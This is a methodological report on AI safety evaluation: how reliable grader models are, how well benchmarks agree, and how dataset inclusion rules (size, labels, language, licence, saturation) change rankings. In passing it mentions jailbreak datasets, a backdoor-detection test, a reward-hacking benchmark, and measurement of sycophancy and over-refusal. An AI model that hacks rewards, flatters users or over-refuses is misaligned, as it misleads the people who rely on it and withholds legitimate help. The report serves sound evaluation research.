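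The finding matters most for attacks that make repeated attempts, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of the responses. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response and the grader's specificity is 98%. If the grader's mistakes are independent, 100 attempts at a request will produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time. In one comparison in the paper, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request would have ranked first by raw success rate. It ranked last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful.

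The graders also tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, August 2026) tested 26 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its graders could label a response harmful, safe or ambiguous. For 16 of the models, it compared the labels that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave to responses on HarmBench and on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts.

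| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Graders gave the same label | 75% | 81% |
| One said harmful and the other safe | 4% | 11% |
| Ambiguous according to GPT-4o | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous according to Llama | 47% | 3% |

Graders that agree on three quarters of responses can still produce very different harm rates. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labeled 6.8% of responses harmful and Llama labeled 15.6% harmful, because Llama gave the harsher label in most of their disagreements. On Simple Safety Tests, the two graders directly contradicted each other more often, but the contradictions nearly cancelled out, and both labeled almost half of the responses harmful.

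Rankings also shifted, mainly because of how ambiguous responses were counted after grading. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the scores with these responses counted as harmful, as safe, as something in between, or not at all. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.5 with Llama's. On Simple Safety Tests, it was about one place with either grader. Many ambiguous responses were incoherent or off-topic, as expected from very small models, so the problem is probably milder for leading systems. Still, any developer who publishes one average should also publish the share of ambiguous responses and how they were counted.

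### Whether benchmarks agree with each other

Two benchmarks that measure the same harm should rank models similarly on it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the average rank correlation between different benchmarks on the same harm category with the average rank correlation between different categories within one benchmark. If scores mainly reflect the harm category, the first correlation should be higher.

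| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories met this standard: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. Three of them passed by less than 0.01, a margin far too small to be meaningful with 13 models. The large gap between correlations of around 0.8 and those of 0.4 or below is better evidence. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another may hold on only one benchmark.

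Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the responses on which graders disagreed most. Some of these responses explained how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. One grader treats such explanations as harmful, while another accepts them unless they include usable steps. Prompts with the same category label also differ between benchmarks, so the graders don't cause all of the disagreement.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, examined how far results carry over between tests of different safety properties. Gringras tested six leading models for social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that adds steps such as a second opinion. Gringras used the 60,112 scored responses to calculate a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation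 in the models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The coefficient was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879.

That interval is too wide to show whether an overall safety score is useless or quite reliable, partly because the calculation uses only five models. In an earlier summary, Gringras gave the coefficient as 0.00 and said that rankings reverse completely across benchmarks, a much stronger claim than the revised analysis supports. Low agreement would be less surprising here than in the crossed study, because a model can be truthful and still refuse too much.

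The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in Gringras's results. Much of this reflects differences in difficulty, which needn't change the order of the models. When tested directly, the models gave the desired answer 90.8% of the time on the bias test and 33.8% on the sycophancy test. The differences between models matter more for rankings. Those that held across benchmarks explained 1.5% of the variance, and those that changed with the benchmark explained 1.9%.

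The top-ranked model could change even when the questions stayed the same. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on 70 multiple-choice items, scoring 57.1% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1%. When the models answered the same items in their own words, Opus led with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a model graded the free-form answers, so the change could come from the format, the grading or both.

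### Choosing and checking a grader

The easiest remedy is to publish the whole grading setup with the score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell list details including the model and its version, the exact instructions, the scale, the threshold and the treatment of examples. Publishing these details lets others repeat the grading but doesn't make it more accurate. Developers could also report the range of scores from several reasonable wordings of the instructions, as Zhang suggests. If they keep the responses, they can do this without running the tested system again.

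Strict rubrics help when the harm lies in specific information, such as instructions for a weapon. They work less well for hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, which can do damage without any technical detail. Zhang's 12 versions all used the same fairly strict definition but still produced very different rates, so a clear definition alone does not ensure consistent results.

Simple grading rules are consistent, but they can repeat the same mistake across many responses. Gringras first detected refusals by keywords, then switched to a model grader. The two agreed only weakly (kappa 0.35), and the keyword rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged 39.3% of 407 intermediate steps as leaking information, while the model grader flagged 4.4%. In a separate test of factual recall, a program misread the word "I" as a multiple-choice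 answer, which helped create a gap of 48 percentage points between two scaffolds. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw responses, which any evaluation can do.

Using several graders works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two graders each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and a response counts as harmful only if both flag it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the combined specificity is 99.96%, and a true rate of 1% is measured as 0.85%. If they always make the same mistakes, the measured rate is 2.9%, the same as with one grader. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that graders' mistakes on difficult responses are closer to the second case. Disagreement between graders is still useful for finding responses that people should read.

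Only people can confirm whether a grader is right, and checking takes less time if they start with the flagged responses. In the example with 10,000 responses, checking the 288 flagged ones would remove every false alarm and leave 90 harmful responses, a rate of 0.9%. But checking only flagged responses can never raise the rate, so people also need to read a random sample of the others. If they read about 3,000 unflagged responses and found none harmful, that would show that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged responses were harmful. People need to repeat these checks as systems change, because a grader that was accurate on blunt refusals may misjudge longer, partly helpful answers.

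Few developers will do this for every model in a ranking. Those that don't should publish each model's range of ranks under several graders, and call one model safer than another only if every grader ranks it as safer.

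## How selection criteria change which datasets remain

Evaluators rarely run every available dataset. They use those that meet their inclusion criteria, such as having human labels or a minimum number of items. Even if each criterion is sensible by itself, four together can reduce 35 datasets to one.

### GuardBench's rules

To build *GuardBench*, a test suite for guard models, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) considered over 100 datasets and kept 35. A dataset had to contain chat, questions, instructions or other text that works as a prompt, with safety labels that fit generally recognised harms. It also had to be public, in English and under a permissive licence. They excluded social media posts, multiple-choice and text-completion tests, labels made by automated tools, and datasets that users would have to rebuild or unlock with a password. They took only the plain harmful requests from datasets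 of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training).

Most of these rules follow from the purpose. A guard reads messages, so multiple-choice questions about safety don't test it well. But the rule against tool-made labels also removed LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real conversations that Kaur used to represent ordinary use. That rule doesn't guarantee human labels either, since the items in 12 of the 35 datasets are labelled by construction.

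Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to "safe" or "unsafe" because many datasets had no harm categories and the rest used different ones. They then added five datasets of their own, four of them translations, for a total of 40.

### Filtering the 35 datasets further

GuardBench publishes the number of test items, the share of unsafe items, the turn structure, the label source and the purpose of each dataset, so anyone can apply stricter rules. Suppose an evaluator wants large, multi-turn datasets with human labels that cover safety in general:

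| Rule added | Datasets left | Names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | |
| At least 1,000 test items | 12 | |
| Multi-turn | 3 | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, HarmfulQA, ProsocialDialog |
| Labels made by people | 2 | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, ProsocialDialog |
| General safety | 1 | ProsocialDialog |

It would be natural to blame the size rule, which removes 23 datasets. But that number depends on the order of the rules:

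| Rule | Removed in the order above | Removed in reverse order | Datasets that fail only this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 test items | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-turn | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Labels made by people | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| General safety | 1 | 13 | 1 |

ProsocialDialog remains when the rules are applied in either order, because a dataset has to pass all of them. The last column doesn't depend on the order either, and it is the most useful one for deciding which rule to relax. Allowing single-turn data would bring back three datasets, and dropping the size rule would bring back two.

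The order in which an evaluator reviews datasets matters for rules that compare datasets with one another. If two datasets overlap and the rule is to drop any that repeats one already accepted, the evaluator keeps whichever they reviewed first.

The two datasets that fail only the size rule are the two parts of DICES. The larger part, DICES 990, has 990 conversations, ten short of the threshold, with 60 to 70 ratings each. Ten more conversations would narrow a confidence interval by about half a percent. Lowering the threshold to 500 would add DICES 990 and ConvAbuse (853 items), leaving four multi-turn datasets with human labels instead of two.

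The size rule also has to specify what it counts. HarmBench has 400 text prompts in its full version, 320 in GuardBench and 299 in *AprielGuard* (2025), which tests a guard model from the company ServiceNow. BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled entries but only 11,088 test items in GuardBench. A threshold of 1,000 removes 23 of GuardBench's 35 datasets, while only 42 of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed have 1,000 entries or fewer. Differences in counting help explain this gap, since Röttger and colleagues' figures can include training data.

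The total number of test items may be the wrong basis for a size threshold. Toxic Chat has 5,083 test items, but only 7% are unsafe. That leaves about 356 for measuring how much harm a guard misses, fewer than AdvBench's 520. If the threshold counted only unsafe items, four of the 12 large datasets would fall below it, including Bot-Adversarial Dialogue with about 935. Requiring both safe and unsafe examples, regardless of size, leaves 16 of the 35 datasets. The other 19 can't be used to measure false alarms, and Bassani and Sanchez warn against basing claims about a guard's quality on good results from those datasets alone.

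### Which harms the filters remove

None of the first three rules mentions a kind of harm, but size and label source are related to subject. Here are the 35 datasets by purpose, next to the nine that have at least 1,000 items and human labels:

| Purpose | All 35 | Large, with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 22 | 4 |
| Hate or stereotypes | 8 | 4 |
| Physical safety | 2 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 0 |
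| Over-refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Controversial topics | 1 | 0 |

The share of datasets about hate or stereotypes rises from 23% to 44% after selection. One likely reason is that hate speech research is older than chatbots and had already produced large, hand-labelled collections. Templates also raise item counts, and two of the four remaining hate datasets consist of templated text. The selection would favour guard models that are good at recognising slurs over those that are good at recognising requests for malware. The only cybersecurity dataset misses the threshold by 23 items, and the only over-refusal dataset, XSTest, has 450 items.

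Four of the nine datasets are about hate or stereotypes, but they contain only 21% of the 55,943 items. ProsocialDialog alone contains 45%. Averaging the nine scores therefore gives hate and stereotypes about twice the weight they would have in a single score pooled across all items.

### Language and licence rules

An English-only rule is easy to apply and removes few datasets, because most are in English. It can still change which guard scores best. Bassani and Sanchez machine-translated about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and native speakers rated the quality of a sample above four out of five on average. On the English originals, the guard MD-Judge had the highest F1, 0.861, just ahead of Llama Guard Defensive at 0.850. On the German versions, MD-Judge fell to 0.683 and Llama Guard Defensive only to 0.819. Llama Guard Defensive also beat MD-Judge in the other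 three languages. A European company that chose a guard using only English data could easily pick the wrong one.

When selection criteria admit other languages, it still matters whether a test was translated or written by native speakers, because the two measure different things. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. One of the 27, IndoSafety, has seven harm categories specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism, that are missing from the standard Western lists. Another, SafetyBench, lost its "Sensitive Topics" category because the right answers to political questions differed between Chinese and English. A rule that every item must work in both languages therefore removes some of the harms that depend most on culture.

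Size rules favour translated data as well. CultureGuard reached 386,000 samples by having a model adapt English data and then machine-translating the result, whereas thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items of BengaliMoralBench by hand. Native data can also be large. AfriHate has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, but it took more than 20 institutions to build. Mustafa and Wu recorded the size of every benchmark but left it out of their scores, because a larger dataset doesn't necessarily better represent how people express harm in a language.

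The review also deliberately included benchmarks that don't focus on languages with few digital resources. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on such languages, a proportion the review couldn't have reported if that focus had been an inclusion criterion.

Reviews have selection rules of their own. For *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) ran a search that returned about 2,500 papers. They stopped at the tenth page of results, after two consecutive pages with nothing relevant, so they probably looked at only about 100 of those papers. They found more candidates through the references in Röttger and colleagues' review and an AI search tool, and included 43 studies in the end. A relevant paper that the search engine ranked low could easily be missing from the review.

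Licence rules also affect the content of the datasets that remain. GuardBench counts CC BY-NC licences as permissive, though they forbid commercial use. A company that can't accept them would lose five of the 35 datasets, including Toxic Chat, whose prompts come from real users of a public chatbot. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, left out three candidates because they had no licence. One was SAFE, which has finer labels than "safe" and "unsafe".

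Emailing a dataset's authors to request a missing licence takes little effort and can make it unnecessary to drop the dataset. Röttger and colleagues wrote to each unlicensed dataset's authors, and at least five datasets gained a licence as a result. Fifteen still had none.

### Saturation as a reason for exclusion

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, wanted to know whether people and AI systems judge safety questions better together than separately. In October, they reported screening more than 40 benchmarks with five criteria:

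- The task had to resemble real oversight work, such as monitoring an AI agent.
- At least 90% of the labels had to be correct, with support from experts or curated answers.
- A screening model had to score below 70%.
- The task had to reflect a current or near-future use of AI.
- The terms of use had to permit the study.

The final suite contained eight datasets, with 3,957 items in total. Saturation was the most common reason for excluding a dataset. For example, the screening model scored 95.8% on a test of finding hidden backdoors in code and 96% on School of Reward Hacks. Other candidates were excluded because they relied on model judgements that nobody had checked against human judgements, or because they were unobtainable. Only one of the final eight, CulturalBench with 1,227 items, would meet a 1,000-item minimum.

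The rule against saturated tests suits this study because if a model is right 96% of the time, human help can correct at most 4% of its answers. In the final suite, people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, which Shi and colleagues call a considerable opportunity. That figure comes from tasks chosen because they are hard for models, and it would probably be smaller across all the oversight tasks the researchers considered, including those that models already do well.

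The cut-off is also imprecise because Shi and colleagues screened each candidate dataset on only 100 to 200 items. With 100 items, a dataset on which the model's true accuracy is 65% would fail about one time in six, and one with a true accuracy of 75% would pass about one time in ten.

Other studies define saturation differently. Desai and colleagues excluded a benchmark if the gap between the best model and the median model was under 5% of the possible range. That removed four of their 56, including two about safety. *InclusionMed* (2026), an audit of health benchmarks that began with 388 candidates, used two rules in its last stage. It excluded a benchmark if the three best models all scored at least 85 out of 100, or if the standard deviation across eight models was no more than 4 points. Here is how these rules would treat two invented benchmarks, with the best model as the screening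 model:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of eight models | 90, 88, 86, 80, 74, 70, 62, 50 | 55, 54, 53, 52, 51, 50, 49, 48 |
| Screening model below 70% | Exclude | Keep |
| Best model at least 5 points above the median | Keep | Exclude |
| *InclusionMed*'s two rules | Exclude | Exclude |

Benchmark A separates the models well, but the best scores are close to the maximum. All the models do about equally badly on benchmark B, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Only A is close to saturation in the usual sense, yet a rule that requires differences between models would exclude B and keep A. An evaluator should therefore state whether the aim is to compare models or to leave room for improvement.

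A third aim is to check that a system is safe, and a saturated test can still be worth running for this. If every leading chatbot refuses all 500 requests in a set, a new version that answers 20 of them has a serious problem. Saturated tests are therefore worth keeping in pre-release checks as an easy way to catch such problems, even though it is sensible to drop them from a ranking.

Saturation also depends on which models are tested and when. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) records the names and scores of the top five models for each benchmark, and whether recent frontier models have been tested on it. Anyone who excludes a dataset as saturated should publish the same details, because a dataset saturated for leading models may still distinguish between small ones.

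### What developers choose

Developers who release a model also select datasets, usually without publishing any criteria. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 releases behind the top 50 models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen releases reported some safety measurement, and 13 reported results on at least one open dataset. Those 13 releases used only 14 open datasets in total, and six of the datasets were used just once. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, appeared in eight releases, and BBQ, a test of social bias, appeared in six.

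Nine popular test suites used 26 open safety datasets between them, but 17 of those datasets appeared in only one suite.

Selecting datasets by popularity makes results comparable with earlier ones but can exclude newer datasets. The five most popular datasets in these releases all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the available datasets were from 2023 or later. One of the five, RealToxicityPrompts, fails two of GuardBench's rules because it is a text-completion test and its labels come from a tool.

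Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models ranked on different benchmarks. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy rankings was 0.15 higher with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Many BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation and have "not answerable" as the correct choice, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Developers of recent commercial models often report BBQ accuracy and no other measure of bias, so they may be reporting mainly how well their models reason.

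Eleven of the 16 releases that reported safety results used undisclosed data, and three of those used only undisclosed data. Such data has the advantage of being harder to train on, but outsiders can't check the developer's rules for choosing items.

### The same filters on newer datasets

GuardBench's list ends in 2024. Newer datasets are more often multi-turn, and many take their labels from models or from how their makers built the items. The ten examples below are not a representative sample. They include SafeRBench (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tests models that write out their reasoning, and the version of AttuneBench that Shi and colleagues used.

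| Dataset | Items | Format | Source of labels | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriHate (2025) | about 75,000 | Single texts | People | Hate speech in African languages |
| SafeRBench (2025) | 1,128 | Single prompts | A model, checked by five people | Six kinds of harm |
| BengaliMoralBench (2026) | 3,000 | Single prompts | People | Bengali moral norms |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) | 1,250 | Prompt and response | People | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
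| AttuneBench, adapted (2026) | 800 | Multi-turn | People | Which of two replies users preferred |
| AICompanionBench (2026) | 2,123 | Conversations | One person, consulting models' votes | Harmful behaviour by AI companions |
| JMedEthicBench (2026) | 2,345 | Three turns | By construction | Medical ethics |
| MTMCS-Bench (2026) | 12,032 | Three turns | By construction | Dialogues about images |
| *Useless but Safe?* (2026) | 5,970 | Multi-turn | By construction | Over-refusal |
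| CompanionSafe (2026) | 1,300 | Up to seven turns | By construction | AI companions |

Nine of the ten datasets have at least 1,000 items, and five of those nine consist of conversations. Requiring human labels removes four of the five. The fifth, AICompanionBench, passes only if the evaluator counts a label as human when the person saw the models' votes before choosing it. The last criterion, that a dataset cover general safety, removes AICompanionBench either way, so no datasets remain.

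When applied first to GuardBench's list, the size rule accounted for most of the removals. In this table, it removes only the adapted AttuneBench, which is also the only multi-turn dataset with labels made by people alone. AttuneBench would pass with a threshold of 500, but its 800 items come from 172 groups of related conversations, so 800 overstates how much independent evidence it provides. The number of conversations in *Useless but Safe?* also overstates its independent evidence, because they start from only 398 questions.

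Requiring human labels also makes less sense for some of these datasets than it did for GuardBench. In CompanionSafe, the tested system generates its replies during the test, so nobody can label them in advance. Requiring stored human labels would therefore exclude all live conversations. A comparable requirement would be that people have checked the grader on a sample of the replies.

### Alternatives to hard cut-offs

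The simplest alternative to dropping small datasets is to pool them. *AprielGuard* pools 11 safety datasets, which range from 100 to 16,266 items and total 44,699. It reduces their labels to safe and unsafe because their categories are incompatible. Pooling keeps small, useful datasets such as XSTest but gives them little influence, because two related datasets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, supply 67% of the items.

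Weighting can change the ranking even when guards have similar scores. Among the guards that gave no written reasoning, Qwen3Guard's lenient setting had the highest overall F1, at 0.89. A simple average of the 11 published scores puts it fourth, at about 0.865, and AprielGuard first, at about 0.879. This average is rough because the scores for the three datasets without safe items are recall, not F1. Neither weighting is correct in general, so an evaluator who pools datasets should publish the score for each and explain the weights.

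Subsampling limits the influence of the largest datasets. Desai and colleagues drew 1,000 items from every benchmark that had more, mainly to reduce computation. But drawing equal numbers from each dataset doesn't balance the harms. With 1,000 items from each of the nine large, human-labelled GuardBench datasets, 44% of the sample would again come from datasets about hate or stereotypes. To balance them, an evaluator has to sample by harm category, which requires labels that mean the same thing across datasets.

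Gao and colleagues designed SafeRBench to be balanced from the start, with 1,128 requests spread evenly over six categories and three levels of risk, or about 63 for each combination. They argue that a balanced set of this size is sufficient and that a larger one would cost too much because reasoning models write long responses. But even if all 63 responses for one combination were harmless, the model's harm rate there could still be as high as about 4.6%.

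If a dataset fails only the rule on human labels, relabelling a sample of it can produce one that passes. HarmfulQA, which has 16,459 multi-turn conversations, is an example. Three people could each label the same random sample of 1,000 conversations, for 3,000 judgements in total. The resulting dataset would pass all four rules. The new labels would contain some errors, but an evaluator could measure how often the three people agreed.

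Bassani and Sanchez also generated text, because many of their sources contained harmful requests but no answers. They prompted a model without safety training to write both safe and unsafe responses, which produced 22,180 question-answer pairs, half of them unsafe. They labeled each pair according to what they had prompted the model to write and checked only a sample by hand.

It is also possible to select individual items instead of whole datasets. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, do this for tests that combine images and text. Their system scores each candidate on how well it separates models, how much harm it provokes, and how different it is from the items already chosen. The measure of separation is

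−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that respond harmfully. The value is 1 if half of the models fail, 0.47 if one in ten fails, and 0 if none does or all do. On the resulting benchmark, the safest and least safe models were 70 percentage points apart, a wider gap than on benchmarks that people had built.

A wide gap makes models easier to rank, but it partly reflects the method, which selects items on which models disagree, so a 70-point gap doesn't mean that the models differ that much in use. The method also gives low priority to requests that almost every model refuses, and these may include the most dangerous ones. A developer could use such a benchmark to rank models and keep a separate set of severe requests, even if models rarely fail on them.

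### Starting from the claim

An evaluator can best avoid arbitrary rules by writing down the claim first and deriving the criteria from it. If the claim is that a guard rarely blocks harmless prompts, the evaluator needs safe prompts with reliable labels, but doesn't need multi-turn data or many harmful items. Nine of GuardBench's prompt datasets contain safe examples, and five of those have at least 1,000 of them. XSTest has only about 250, but its prompts are deliberately difficult, so the evaluator might keep it and report it separately.

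Testing whether a guard catches harmful replies in long conversations requires conversations in which the label applies to the assistant's reply. GuardBench's multi-turn column doesn't show whether a dataset has such labels, because the guard has to judge the last message, which can come from the user or the assistant. A small dataset with labels on the assistant's replies would be better evidence than a large one without them.

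The evaluator can then choose a minimum size based on how low a harm rate they want to rule out, or how small a difference matters, instead of using a round number. If no dataset is large enough, making a weaker claim is usually better than using a large dataset about something else.

Poor documentation makes it harder to select datasets by harm. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed, only 72 state explicitly which risks they cover. For the other 138, a person would have to read the items to find out. Reading the items is worthwhile anyway, because a dataset's name or category label can be misleading.

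### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator who can adjust the rules after seeing the results can often choose the winner, even without meaning to. GuardBench's published scores provide an example. Take the multi-turn datasets with human labels and average each guard's F1 across them:

| Minimum size | Datasets | Llama Guard Defensive | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, ProsocialDialog | 0.697 | 0.686 |
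| 500 items | The same two, ConvAbuse and DICES 990 | 0.628 | 0.658 |

Both thresholds are easy to defend, but each makes a different guard the best of those tested. A reader who saw only one of these rows couldn't tell how much the result depended on the threshold. Fixing the threshold before running the guards removes the temptation to choose one for the result it gives, although the fixed threshold may still not be the right one. The evaluator should also report the results under one or two other reasonable rules. If the order of the guards changes, as it does here, the data don't clearly favour either one.

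Researchers sometimes find a good reason to change their selection only after making it. Shi and colleagues withdrew two datasets they had already accepted. They dropped BBEH Mini because they judged it too unrealistic and its difficulty was delaying the human raters, and they dropped a version of SafeAgentBench that overlapped heavily with one they kept. They disclosed both withdrawals, noting that unreported removals make such results impossible to reproduce. Publishing the names and reasons at least lets readers judge whether the removals were likely to favour a particular result. Publishing any existing scores for the withdrawn datasets would show whether they did.

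Written rules can still be ambiguous. Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as whether native speakers had produced the data. When the second author rescored 12 of them without seeing the first scores, the two agreed exactly 51% of the time. On native data, the weighted kappa was 0.21, so a rule such as "only native data" would have admitted different benchmarks depending on who applied it. After checking the 48 disagreements against the original papers, they changed 18 of the first scores and tightened four definitions. Before the evaluator tests any systems, two people should apply any rule that requires judgement.

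Röttger and colleagues set a good standard for how evaluators should document dataset selection. Two of them reviewed each candidate, and they published both the datasets they kept and the ones they excluded, with the reasons for exclusion. Someone who disagrees with one rule can therefore restore the datasets it removed without repeating the whole search.
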